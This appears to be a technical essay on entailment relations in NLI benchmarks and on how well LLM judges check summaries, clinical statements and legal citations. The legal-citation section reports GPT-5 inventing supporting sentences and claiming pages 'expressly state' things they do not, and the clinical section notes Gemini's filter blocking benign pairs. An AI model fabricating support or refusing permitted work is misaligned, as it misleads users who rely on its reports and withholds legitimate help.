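The relation labelled in CB is speaker commitment, which holds when readers judge that the premise's writer or speaker is certain that the hypothesis is true. That person may be wrong. If a letter dated 25 December reads "I'm sure the bank is open today", the writer is committed to the bank being open, but a typical reader would infer that it is closed.

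Someone checking a citation usually wants the named source to fully support the claim. Graders' rules differ, but a strict one would require the whole claim to follow from what the source asserts, together with ordinary background knowledge. Hints from the author and evidence from elsewhere would not count.

Two texts are equivalent if each entails the other, and this is the right relation for deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a measure of how unsure a model is, depends on it. It is calculated by sampling several answers to one question, grouping the answers that entail each other, and computing −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability. The result is zero if all the answers fall into one group and high if they scatter over many, in which case the model is probably guessing.

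This is how four pairs fare under the five relations:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict implication | RTE's inference | Speaker commitment | Full support | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John bought a novel yesterday. | John bought a book. | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| There are Algerians in Paris. | There are Algerians in France. | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Most of the passengers survived. | Most of the passengers survived, but some died. | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
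| According to analysts, the accord doesn't suggest Japan is opening up to more foreign takeovers. | Japan is not opening up to more foreign takeovers. | no | arguable | yes | no | no |

The pairs about the novel, the Algerians and the passengers come from Korman and colleagues, with a longer hypothesis about the passengers. The takeover pair is the CB item about General Motors with its hypothesis negated, so the "yes" for commitment reflects CB's official label. The other verdicts are based on the definitions.

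The pair about the passengers is the most awkward for a grader. The premise would still be true if nobody had died, but "most" suggests "not all", because an author who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. A typical reader therefore infers that some people died, and semantic entropy would put the two sentences in the same group. Yet a newspaper that printed "some died" and cited only the premise would be making a claim that isn't in its source.

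RTE's relation also differs from strict implication when texts get longer or form a chain. Korman and colleagues point out that it is nonmonotonic: adding text to the premise can undo an entailment. If the next paragraph adds that the last missing passenger has turned up safe, the inference about deaths no longer holds. A judge that sees only a retrieved passage can therefore correctly find an entailment that does not hold for the whole document.

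The relation isn't transitive either. If a report makes a summary most likely true, and the summary makes a headline most likely true, the report may still not make the headline most likely true, because each step adds a little doubt. Checking each step separately therefore doesn't replace checking the headline against the report.

A user with a written grading rule can relabel 100 RTE pairs under it to measure how much it differs from RTE's rule. If 10 labels change, a judge that matches every RTE label will be right on only 90 of the pairs under the user's rule.

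### How CB turns ratings into labels

For each CommitmentBank passage, de Marneffe and colleagues asked at least eight native English speakers how certain the passage's speaker was that the embedded clause was true. The scale ran from +3 (certain it is true) through 0 (not certain either way) to −3 (certain it is false). They added the negative half to an existing version of the question so that raters could record a belief that the clause was false.

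Jiang and de Marneffe labelled a passage "entailment" if at least 80% of its ratings were between 1 and 3, "contradiction" if at least 80% were between −3 and −1, and "neutral" if at least 80% were 0. With eight raters, at least seven have to agree. Ratings of 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give the label "entailment", but if one of the 1s becomes a 0, the passage is excluded from the test.

This procedure discards the strength of the commitment. The average rating for the takeover clause was −1.2, a mild belief that it is false, but the item gets the same label as one that every rater put at −3. The procedure also makes neutral items rare, because the neutral label covers one point on the scale and each of the other labels covers three. Only 37 of the 556 items are neutral, including one with the question "Would you say that Abie was clever?"

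#### Why "I don't think that P" can mean not-P

People hear "I don't think it's raining" as "I think it isn't raining". Literally, the sentence only denies that the speaker believes it's raining, so it would be true of someone who had never considered the weather. Linguists call this effect neg-raising, because the "not" seems to have moved from the lower clause up to the main verb.

A common explanation is that listeners assume someone who brings up a matter has an opinion about it. A speaker who says they don't think it's raining has denied thinking that it is, so listeners conclude that the speaker thinks it isn't.

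The effect sometimes occurs with "know" as well. In one telephone conversation in the CommitmentBank, a pet owner says, "I don't know uh that I'd trade my dog in for the world." Listeners would take this to mean that the owner would not trade the dog, rather than that the owner is undecided. De Marneffe and colleagues use the example to explain why the scale needs a negative half, since software that extracts facts should record that the owner will not make the trade.

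Neg-raising strongly affects CB because 265 of the original 1,200 passages contain a negated "think". Handling it well is a useful skill, but the resulting label describes an opinion. If a summary of a witness interview turns "I don't think the gate was locked" into "The gate was not locked", CB's relation supports the summary, but a court reporter would want "The witness didn't think the gate was locked".

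World knowledge also affects the ratings. In one newspaper passage, the author asks whether people who give strangers their credit-card numbers really believe that the number is just for verification. Readers can tell that the author doesn't think it is, because they know that card numbers are sensitive, but the author never states this, so a citation would have no statement to rely on.

### The dispute over what to count

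Dagan and colleagues described their definition of textual entailment as "clearly not mature yet" and expected others to refine it. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch discussed the definition in 2005, and Manning replied to them in 2006. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski summarise the exchange in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*.

Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition that would limit how much world knowledge readers could use and separate three kinds of inference that RTE had mixed together. The first is entailment in the narrow sense, as from "novel" to "book". The second is conventional implicature, which comes from the meaning of a particular word. For example, the "but" in "She is rich but honest" suggests that honesty is surprising in the rich. The third is conversational implicature, which comes from what a cooperative speaker would have said, as when "most" suggests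 "not all". A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature without contradiction ("most of them survived, in fact all of them did"), but not an entailment.

Manning objected to having experts prescribe which inferences are allowed. He thought that the annotation task should come naturally to untrained people, and that language software should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract of a talk he gave that year, *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), describes the aim as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with whatever common sense is needed. If a news item reports that someone took the helm of a shipping company in 1992, readers will infer that this person ran the company. A search engine that failed to make this inference because "helm" is a metaphor would be of little use.

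Both sides preferred the word "inference" to "entailment", because the task had moved away from what logicians mean by entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski write that researchers never formally settled the dispute, but that later data sets mostly followed Manning by giving ordinary readers light instructions. They describe a choice between a precise definition that may be impractical and a natural one that may be ill-defined.

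The distinctions that Zaenen and colleagues wanted are more useful for choosing an entailment judge than natural judgments alone, because a grader usually has a rule and needs to know which kinds of inference the judge accepts. Annotators could have kept the natural judgments and also labelled each pair with its type of inference. A user with a strict rule could then leave out the pairs that rely on implicature and recompute the accuracy. Without those labels, RTE accuracy covers a mixture of inference types in proportions the user doesn't know.

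A stricter definition wouldn't have ended the disagreements. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote NLI pairs from abstracts in a mathematics journal. They tried to include only immediate, uncontroversial inferences that needed as little mathematical knowledge as possible. In a later check, mathematicians on the team still disagreed about 9 of 89 pairs. One difficult premise was that some axioms "resemble" those for a certain kind of category. Some people may take "resemble" to mean that the axioms are practically the same, and others that they are different.

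Another pair has the premise that the writers worked through numerous examples and the hypothesis that they worked through two. The mathematicians judged this an entailment, since anyone who has done numerous examples has done two. The language models did not, perhaps because "two examples" normally suggests only two, and a grader could reasonably be expected to give either verdict.

### What "not entailed" hides

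RTE gives the same negative label to hypotheses that the text contradicts and hypotheses that it leaves open. In the earlier example of the council that postponed its bridge repairs until spring, suppose one summary gives the new date as autumn and another adds that the repairs will cost two million pounds. The source entails neither detail. But an editor has to correct the date, whereas the cost may be accurate and only need another source. Someone counting how often a summariser gets its source wrong should count the wrong date as an error and may want to count the unsupported cost separately.

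RTE groups contradiction and neutral pairs under one label, "not entailment", so a judge can get every RTE pair right and still be unable to tell the two apart. CB labels neutral pairs separately, but its validation set has only five of them, so it can hardly measure this skill.

The results from de Paiva and colleagues show how much the merged label can hide. Their main test had 93 pairs for each of the three labels. The right-hand column below recalculates each model's accuracy from their table of errors, treating contradiction and neutral as one label:

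| Model | Accuracy with three labels (%) | Accuracy with two labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 91.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4 | 88.5 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3 | 79.9 | 92.8 |

Llama 3 made 56 errors with three labels, and 36 of them disappear when "neutral" and "contradiction" are merged into one label. Most of those 36 were neutral pairs that it called contradictions. GPT-4 made more errors than Claude 3 with three labels but one fewer with two, so the choice of labels could change which model a user picks. These are older models and the texts are about category theory, so the percentages may not apply to current judges. But merging the labels removes errors for any judge that confuses claims the source doesn't mention with claims it contradicts.

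### When readers disagree

RTE's definition assumes a typical reader, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether there is one. They took 100 short pairs from each of five NLI data sets, including the second RTE competition, and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

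The ratings for a pair should form a single hump around the right answer if disagreement is only noise, but may form two if readers interpret the texts differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both kinds of curve to some of the ratings and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one hump, but about 20% had a substantial second one. In one of these, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and adding more raters wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

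The RTE pairs showed the least variation, though the five sets were similar. Even so, the raters' majority verdict matched the original label on only 69% of the RTE pairs, far below the 93.6% human accuracy in SuperGLUE. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave light instructions and cut the sliding scale into three equal parts, while the people tested for SuperGLUE first practised on RTE's own labels. The difference suggests that some of RTE's standard is a convention people have to learn.

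People disagreed more when they had more context. In a second experiment, they compared two words, then two sentences containing them, then a paragraph and a sentence, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Tiredness might explain some of this, because paragraphs take more effort to read. But the tendency to split into two groups roughly doubled between words and sentences, which random inattention wouldn't produce, and it didn't fall with paragraphs. Giving people the full source probably won't make them agree about what it supports.

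#### A hundred opinions per pair

ChaosNLI, a data set from 2020, has 100 human labels for each of more than 4,500 items from three existing NLI sets. *Lost in Inference*, by Madaan and colleagues, reports that the majority of the 100 labels differs from the original label for 32% of the items from MNLI, a large set with premises from many kinds of text. The ChaosNLI items are harder than average, so the share across all of MNLI is probably lower.

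One premise is "Sorry but that's how it is." The hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The right label depends on whether "sorry" is an apology. Of the 100 people, 48 chose entailment, 40 chose contradiction and 12 chose neutral. The original label is contradiction, so a model that answers "entailment" is marked wrong even though that was the most common answer.

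Madaan and colleagues therefore also compared the whole spread of human labels with the probabilities that a model gives to the three answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for human shares P, model probabilities Q and their average M is

> JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the item about apologies, a model that puts all its probability on "contradiction" has a divergence of about 0.40 from the human labels. A model that gives entailment 50%, neutral 10% and contradiction 40% has a divergence of about 0.001. Ordinary accuracy counts the first model as right and the second as wrong, even though the second matches the human labels almost exactly.

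Six Llama and Mistral models without instruction tuning produced label distributions closer to the human ones than chance or BERT-era models did, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. But the models' distributions were still much further from the human ones than those of two groups of people were from each other. A judge's stated probability of "supported" was therefore not a good estimate of how many readers would agree.

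A 2024 study found that NLI still separated models. Most of its five datasets clearly separated small models from large ones, and the best model stayed below 70% on the hardest. However, all 40 of that model's MNLI errors that the researchers examined involved some ambiguity. Above a certain accuracy, such a test may measure which side a model takes when readers disagree. RTE and CB weren't among the five datasets, and the largest model was Llama 3.1 405B, so the study doesn't show whether NLI separates the leading models of 2026.

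### What filtering for agreement removes

RTE and CB exclude items on which annotators disagreed. For CB, Jiang and de Marneffe dropped 644 of the 1,200 passages for this reason.

Removing disputed pairs makes sense because, when nearly everyone agrees on a label, a model that gives a different one has almost certainly made a mistake, whereas an "error" on a disputed pair may be a reasonable opinion. But it also removes most of the claims that two editors would argue over and might want a judge to settle, leaving pairs that almost any careful reader could have settled.

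Filtering disputed claims out of a test can greatly raise the measured accuracy. Madaan and colleagues found that their biggest model was often near its maximum accuracy where people agreed, and became less accurate as the human labels spread out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge matches a user's own verdict on 95% of 800 clear claims and 60% of 200 disputed ones. Its accuracy over all 1,000 claims is 88%, but a test without the disputed claims would have put it at 95%.

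Filtering matters less to someone who mainly wants to save labour. If most claims are easy and there are too many to read, a judge that is reliable only on easy claims is useful, provided it can pass the others to a person. RTE and CB can't show whether a judge can identify the claims it should pass on.

### Where the everyday relation is the right one

The strongest argument for step 3 is that many graders are meant to judge what readers would infer. Strict implication would be much too strict a standard for most of them, since a summary would fail for changing "Algerians in Paris" to "Algerians in France". In search and question answering, a grader usually has to judge whether a passage would satisfy someone who asked the question, and RTE's annotators built many of their pairs with that use in mind.

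Sometimes even implicatures should count. A company that checks its advertisements for misleading claims needs to know what customers will take them to mean, even if the words don't commit it to that meaning. "Most of our customers had no side effects" leaves readers thinking that some did, and "clinically tested" leaves many thinking that the product passed. For this purpose, a judge that draws the same inferences as typical readers, including unjustified ones, is better than one that accepts only what logically follows.

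CB's relation is useful for tasks such as checking whether an article has represented an interview fairly, which depends on what the speaker believes. If a minister says "I don't think we'll raise taxes", an article may fairly report that the minister doesn't expect a rise, but a judge that considered only the literal meaning would wrongly reject that report.

Even for these uses, the model has to accept and reject the same inferences that readers do. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini infer facts from 30 short texts and then reject the inferences they judged unsupported. People judged the same inferences. On texts about social situations, Mistral rejected 22.5% of the inferences and people rejected 7.0%. On shorter, more factual texts, the figures were 14.8% and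 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is modest evidence, because different groups of people judged the two kinds of text and neither model is a leading one. But most RTE premises resemble the factual texts, and a model that agrees with readers on such texts may still be too strict when it judges a summary of a novel or a family dispute.

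## Whether the skill carries over to grading tasks

By 2019, NLI models came close to human accuracy on the standard test sets, but *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke et al., 2019) concluded that they weren't yet good enough to check summaries. The study took models trained on NLI sets and, without training them further, used them to pick which of several automatic summaries of a news article was best supported by the article. *SummaC* (Laban et al., 2021) adds that choosing summaries this way could even increase the number of errors.

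Other researchers reused one of the 2019 tests. It has 373 sentences from news articles, each paired with two summary sentences by the same summariser, one consistent with the source and one not. A grader gets an item right by scoring the consistent sentence higher, so guessing would get about half right. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) reports that a question-answering method beat the two NLI models from 2019. The method generates questions, answers them from the summary and again from the source, and compares the answers. According to *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), even a set of rules about grammatical relations between words did better than some NLI models.

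Grading differs from a standard NLI set in at least five ways, and any of them could explain these failures:

- The premise is much longer, perhaps a whole article or report.
- The evidence for one claim may be spread over several places in it.
- The hypothesis may make a dozen claims, and one bad claim makes it unsupported.
- The content may be specialised, such as medicine or law.
- A model wrote the hypothesis. Its mistakes are fluent and often reuse the source's own words.

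### Comparing sentence with sentence

Laban and colleagues blamed the length of the texts. In their example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the four-sentence article. A good NLI model given both full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then ran the same model on all twelve pairs of one article sentence and one summary sentence, and kept the highest score for each summary sentence. The first two summary sentences scored 0.98 and 0.99, and the unsupported one scored 0.04.

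The simple version of their method averages these three numbers, which gives 0.67. A trained version uses all the scores for each summary sentence instead of only the highest. On six collections of human-labelled summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, 5 points better than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. In an earlier test by other researchers, NLI models used on whole documents scored 52% at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones.

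The models' skill was useful only on inputs that resembled their training data. Even when the input was shortened to fit, the method gave the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

Averaging also makes the score depend on the length of the summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89, so the unsupported sentence that pulled a short summary down to 0.67 lowers the score of a long one much less. The lowest sentence score is more useful to someone who has to catch every error. Splitting can't help when the evidence is spread across sentences. Suppose one sentence of an article reports that the museum's director has resigned, and another that she had run it since 2009. Neither sentence alone entails that the museum's director since 2009 has resigned.

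*Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) supports the length explanation. A model trained on MultiNLI, a large set with short premises, ranked single sentences reasonably well but not whole summaries. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports that adding deliberately difficult NLI pairs to the training data significantly raised accuracy on the 2019 ranking data, so overly easy training pairs were also a cause. A later NLI-based grader, in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024), still missed many errors in summary sentences that shared most of their words with the source (an example would be a sentence that copies the source but drops a "not").

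### The same models on NLI sets and on clinical notes

All of those were small models trained specifically on NLI. For prompted language models, the most direct test of step 4 is *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024), in which language models broke 2,168 hospital notes into short factual statements. To check the results, a judge had to decide whether a note supported each statement and whether the list of statements supported each sentence of the note. Discharge summaries, the longest kind of note, averaged about 2,250 tokens.

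To choose the judge, they ran five models with one prompt on four NLI sets and on 2,468 pairs from the clinical task that experts had labelled. Two of the NLI sets have specialised content: SciTail comes from school science questions and MedNLI from patients' medical histories. The judge had to give one of two labels, entailed or not. The table gives accuracies, with the average of the four NLI sets added:

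| Model | SciTail (%) | MedNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) | SNLI (%) | NLI average (%) | Clinical pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.4 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.9 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.0 | 80.2 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 55.2 |

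The models ranked almost the same as on the NLI sets. Only GPT-4o mini and Gemini changed places, possibly because of how Gemini was scored. Its content filter blocked 99 of the clinical pairs, and Munnangi and colleagues left those out of its score. If they had counted them as errors, Gemini would have scored about 85%, and the ranking would have been identical.

Llama 3 8B, in the last row, answered "entailed" far too often on the NLI sets. It judged 87% to 99% of the entailed pairs there correctly, but its "entailed" answers were often wrong. On the clinical pairs it recognised only 45% of the entailed ones, partly because a program couldn't parse 36% of its answers and the scoring treated those as "not entailed". On the NLI sets, less than 1% of its answers couldn't be parsed. The model may have read the clinical notes better than its score suggests, but it is no use as a judge if it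 can't keep to the answer format on long inputs.

#### The clinicians' 1,036 pairs

Munnangi and colleagues chose GPT-4o and tested it on another 1,036 pairs labelled by seven clinical experts. They didn't test the other models on these pairs, so their results don't show whether the models would rank the same way on them. Accuracy was 86.7%, about 5 points below GPT-4o's NLI average, and they call GPT-4o a reasonable proxy for human judgment.

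However, GPT-4o accepted 96.1% of the statements that the experts considered supported but rejected only 64.7% of the unsupported ones. It wrongly accepted about 110 of roughly 310 unsupported pairs. Munnangi and colleagues had expected it to reject 87% when they decided how many pairs to label. About 70% of all the pairs were entailed, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 70% of the time.

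GPT-4o's typical mistake on the clinical pairs was to accept an unsupported one, which could not have been predicted from its NLI results. Its precision, recall and accuracy on each NLI set imply that it rejected between 94% and 98% of the non-entailed pairs, and its typical mistake there was to reject an entailed pair.

Medical vocabulary can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o rejected 98% of the non-entailed pairs in MedNLI, which also draws its premises from hospital records. But MedNLI's premises are single sentences, and many of its non-entailed hypotheses contradict them outright. The clinical experts applied a stricter rule to subtler cases. In one example from their instructions, the text mentions a fluid build-up that has "increased from prior scan", and the claim is that the CT scan shows this increase. The claim fails because the text never mentions CT. A judge can easily miss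 one added detail like that, and experts can too. On the pairs that two experts labelled, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, so another expert might have sided with GPT-4o on some of the 110.

### Evidence that has to be combined

The five models in the clinical comparison were all general-purpose. Munnangi and colleagues also tried older models such as RoBERTa early on, and these did consistently worse than the leading language models. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* that a model trained specifically on NLI can have an excellent NLI score and still grade badly. They built a test from ten existing data sets, most of them with premises several sentences long. Three are NLI sets, and two use written explanations as premises. The other five come from reading comprehension, where a program combined each question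 and answer option into a statement. Only the statement made from the right option should count as supported by the passage, so these five closely resemble grading an answer against a source.

Sanyal and colleagues gave 100 items from each set to people and to several models. Their score is the average of the F1 for "support" and the F1 for "not support". The averages over each group of sets are:

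| | Three NLI sets | Five reading comprehension sets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| People | 0.76 | 0.72 |

RoBERTa's NLI score would have made it seem as good a judge as GPT-4 and clearly better than Flan-T5. But on reading comprehension it was the worst of the four by a wide margin, while the general-purpose models lost only 4 to 6 points. A model can evidently learn the patterns specific to NLI datasets so well that its score on them no longer indicates how it handles other material.

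Over all ten sets, GPT-4 scored 0.75 and people 0.73. GPT-4 did better than people where the answer depended on several steps or on details from different parts of a long passage. For example, a premise about the film *Joe* mentions in passing that its script adapts a 1991 novel, and the hypothesis is that *Joe* was a book before it was a film. People were more reliable on short, simple deductions, such as recognising that if sea air can cause scurvy, and scurvy is a disease, then sea air can cause a disease. This is encouraging for grading long documents, because GPT-4 did best where human graders get tired. It also means that people's errors don't reliably predict where a model will fail.

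Each set has only 100 items, so the differences between people and GPT-4 on single sets are imprecise. The labels are also debatable. On two of the reading comprehension sets, pairs of annotators agreed only 51% and 54% of the time, partly because a "wrong" answer to a question about everyday life may be plausible.

Sanyal and colleagues also trained Flan-T5 further on a mixture of these kinds of data. When they trained it to decide which of two hypotheses a premise supports better, its average on the full test sets rose from 0.71 to 0.78, just below GPT-4's 0.79. They then used it to discard explanations that didn't support their own conclusions before a model answered a multiple-choice question, and accuracy rose by 6% on average over three data sets. So an entailment judge can improve another system's output, provided its training covers more than NLI.

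#### When a small NLI model is enough

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, seem at first to contradict this. They collected 3,000 answers by five language models to questions from five data sets, and had three people judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. DeBERTa, an off-the-shelf NLI model several hundred times smaller than their estimate for GPT-4o, agreed with the human majority on 83.6% of the answers, the same share as GPT-4o. Adding a simple check for whether the reference appears word for word in the answer raised DeBERTa's score to 84.5%. Their abstract gives 89.9%, but their results table doesn't. About 73% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would also have scored about 73%.

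The small model did well here because the task was close to ordinary NLI. Both texts were answers to the same question and the reference was usually short, so there was no passage to search. RoBERTa had to find or infer the evidence in a passage, and NLI training had hardly prepared it for that. DeBERTa had also trained on much more varied data, with 33 data sets converted to NLI form.

The small model took the answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis. This suits long answers, because an answer that contains the reference still entails it when it adds a correct explanation. The same is true when the addition is false, so the method measures only whether the right answer is present. A user who also cares about false additions would need a second check against a source.

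The better graders did much worse on specialist content. They agreed with people on more than 90% of the answers to SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles, but on only 65% to 74% of the answers to medical exam questions. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, scored 56% overall, and its verdicts barely correlated with the human ones. Balamurali and Cheng attribute this to their requirement that it reply with a single digit.

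### Choosing a judge by its NLI score

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) rely on step 4 openly in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, which studies whether models can explain away an apparent contradiction. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" seem to conflict, but not if she buys it for her coworkers. They count an explanation as successful if it doesn't contradict the first statement and the two together entail the second. The judge therefore answers ordinary NLI questions with an ordinary NLI prompt, so they argue that a model that is better at NLI should be a more reliable judge.

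Thirteen models were tested on the ChaosNLI items for which at least 80 of the 100 annotators had chosen the same label. Google's Gemma 4 31B came first with 94.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 93.1%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 289 items, which would mean Gemma got four more right than Terra. Gemma scored 100% on the items with at least 90% agreement and 75.1% on all items regardless of agreement.

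The filter matters because the 94.5% was measured on much easier items than the pairs in the study, which people disagreed about. Chan and colleagues used the 275 pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label, and on average only 62% of people had chosen it. Gemma labeled 195 of the 275 as contradictions, so it agreed with the most common human label on 71% of them. Chan and colleagues dropped the other 80, which was sensible because a judge can't tell whether an explanation has resolved a contradiction it did not detect.

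They also tested the judge with explanations designed to fool it, which reuse words from both statements without reconciling them. In one pair about the Cold War, the first statement is that many Americans suspected Communists had infiltrated Washington, and the second is that Communists assisted the American government. In the misleading explanation, the suspicious Americans, not the Communists, are eager to assist the government. Gemma accepted 2% of the misleading explanations written by GPT-5.6 Terra and 3 of the 50 (6%) written by people. With a sample of 50, the true rate for the human-written explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

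This is a good result, and more informative about the judge than the 94.5%. But it covers only one kind of mistake, accepting explanations that should be rejected, so a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Gemma didn't reject everything. It accepted more than 60% of the explanations by the best model in the study, but the adversarial test doesn't measure how many of those acceptances were right.

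### The right case and the wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 configurations of recent models on a task much closer to citation checking. The model receives a paragraph from a legal document with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page or case, and decides whether the source supports the point. The valid examples are real citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs. Verma created the invalid ones by changing the citation to an unrelated case (easy), another case from the same document (medium, possible only for the court opinions), or the wrong page of the right case (hard).

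A "positive" in this study is a citation that the model flags as unsupported. Recall is the share of invalid citations that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of valid citations that it flags by mistake. (In most entailment work, "entailed" is the positive label, so the terms would be the other way round.) These are the results for five of the configurations, in per cent:

| Model | Opinions: unrelated case flagged | Opinions: wrong page flagged | Opinions: valid flagged | Briefs: wrong page flagged | Briefs: valid flagged |
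|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.8 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

The 14 models flagged 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. In briefs, they flagged 52% to 83% of wrong pages, with false positive rates from 5% to 52%. Court opinions were harder, and the models flagged 37% to 61% of wrong pages in them, with false positive rates from 4% to 44%.

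GPT-4o had the highest recall for wrong pages in court opinions, but it also flagged 35% of the valid citations there and half of the valid citations in briefs. Much of its recall therefore comes from flagging many citations, whether or not they are valid. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest recall, but its flags are far more reliable. If invalid citations were as common as valid ones, its flags in briefs would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o.

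Verma examined the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted. In one case, the citation quotes a court's remark that statements must be analysed in context, but the substituted page is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and supplied a supporting sentence that isn't on it. In about two-thirds of these errors, GPT-5 wrote in its rationale that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it doesn't contain. Verma's explanation is that models accept a page because it is on the right topic. GPT-5 may also have remembered the famous parts of these opinions from training, which would be attestation bias, as described earlier, but Verma didn't test for this.

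In 92% of the missed citations that contained a verbatim quotation, the quotation was not on the page. An ordinary text search would have detected this with very little computation, so a citation checker should run one before querying a model.

A stricter prompt told the models to check quotations and not to accept a page merely for its topic. It raised both recall on wrong pages and the false positive rate for every model, and Verma concludes that it made them more likely to flag any citation, not better at picking out the wrong ones. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash on court opinions, where it flagged 19 points more of the wrong pages and 25 points more of the valid citations. The conclusion fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because the stricter prompt improved its results on briefs. Its recall on wrong pages there rose from 54.0% to 77.3%, while its false positive rate rose only from 5.4%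 to 7.1%.

Some of the labels are probably wrong, because a neighbouring page may happen to support the point and a real citation may be a poor one. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the labels 84% to 88% of the time. Labelling errors might account for some of the missed pages, but not for 40% or more of them.

### Whether the verdict follows the content

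The wrong-page test changes what the source supports while leaving the topic alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this idea into a general test of judges. A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the relevant content, and only then. They measure the two halves separately:

> invariance S = share of edits that leave the relevant content alone and leave the verdict unchanged
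>
> sensitivity R = share of edits that change the relevant content and change the verdict

S and R each mean little without the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1, and neither is responding to what the text means. Most earlier work on judges, including the comparison of reworded instructions in JudgeSense, measured only whether verdicts stay the same when they should.

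Chen and colleagues tried this on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, which matters for summaries and citations. Some of their edits widened a claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more confident, such as by deleting "may". The control edits changed only the format, the register or the order of the clauses. Without knowing which version was edited, three annotators judged whether each edit made the claim stronger than its evidence allowed. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't. The researchers excluded two kinds of control edit because the annotators couldn't agree on whether adding words to a claim had changed it.

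Seven judges scored the claims on a scale, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 90% or more. Average invariance was 94.5%, but average sensitivity was only 31.9%. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the changes that mattered, while Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. The judges did better with claims that covered too much (38%) than with claims stated too confidently (26%). The verdict changed only 21% of the time when an edit removed a hedge. GPT-4 showed the same weakness in 2023, accepting most hypotheses that dropped an "allegedly".

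These figures depend partly on the cut-off, since a looser one would have caught more changes but also reacted to more harmless edits. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the leading models of 2026 may do much better. But people often choose inexpensive models because they have thousands of texts to grade.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason why agreement with human labels can hide the problem. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length and punctuation, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in four public sets of preference judgments. A judge could do fairly well on such a set without using the content.

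### What a high NLI score predicts

GPT-4o appears in enough of these studies to show what happens to one model as the task changes. Some of the figures below aren't in the papers themselves but follow from the scores that are:

| What GPT-4o judged | Supported items accepted (%) | Unsupported items rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87 | 97 |
| MultiNLI | 82 | 97 |
| SciTail | 84 | 94 |
| MedNLI | 76 | 98 |
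| Answers against a reference | 82 | 87 |
| Clinical notes and statements | 96 | 65 |
| Briefs, right or wrong page | 49 | 80 |
| Court opinions, right or wrong page | 65 | 61 |

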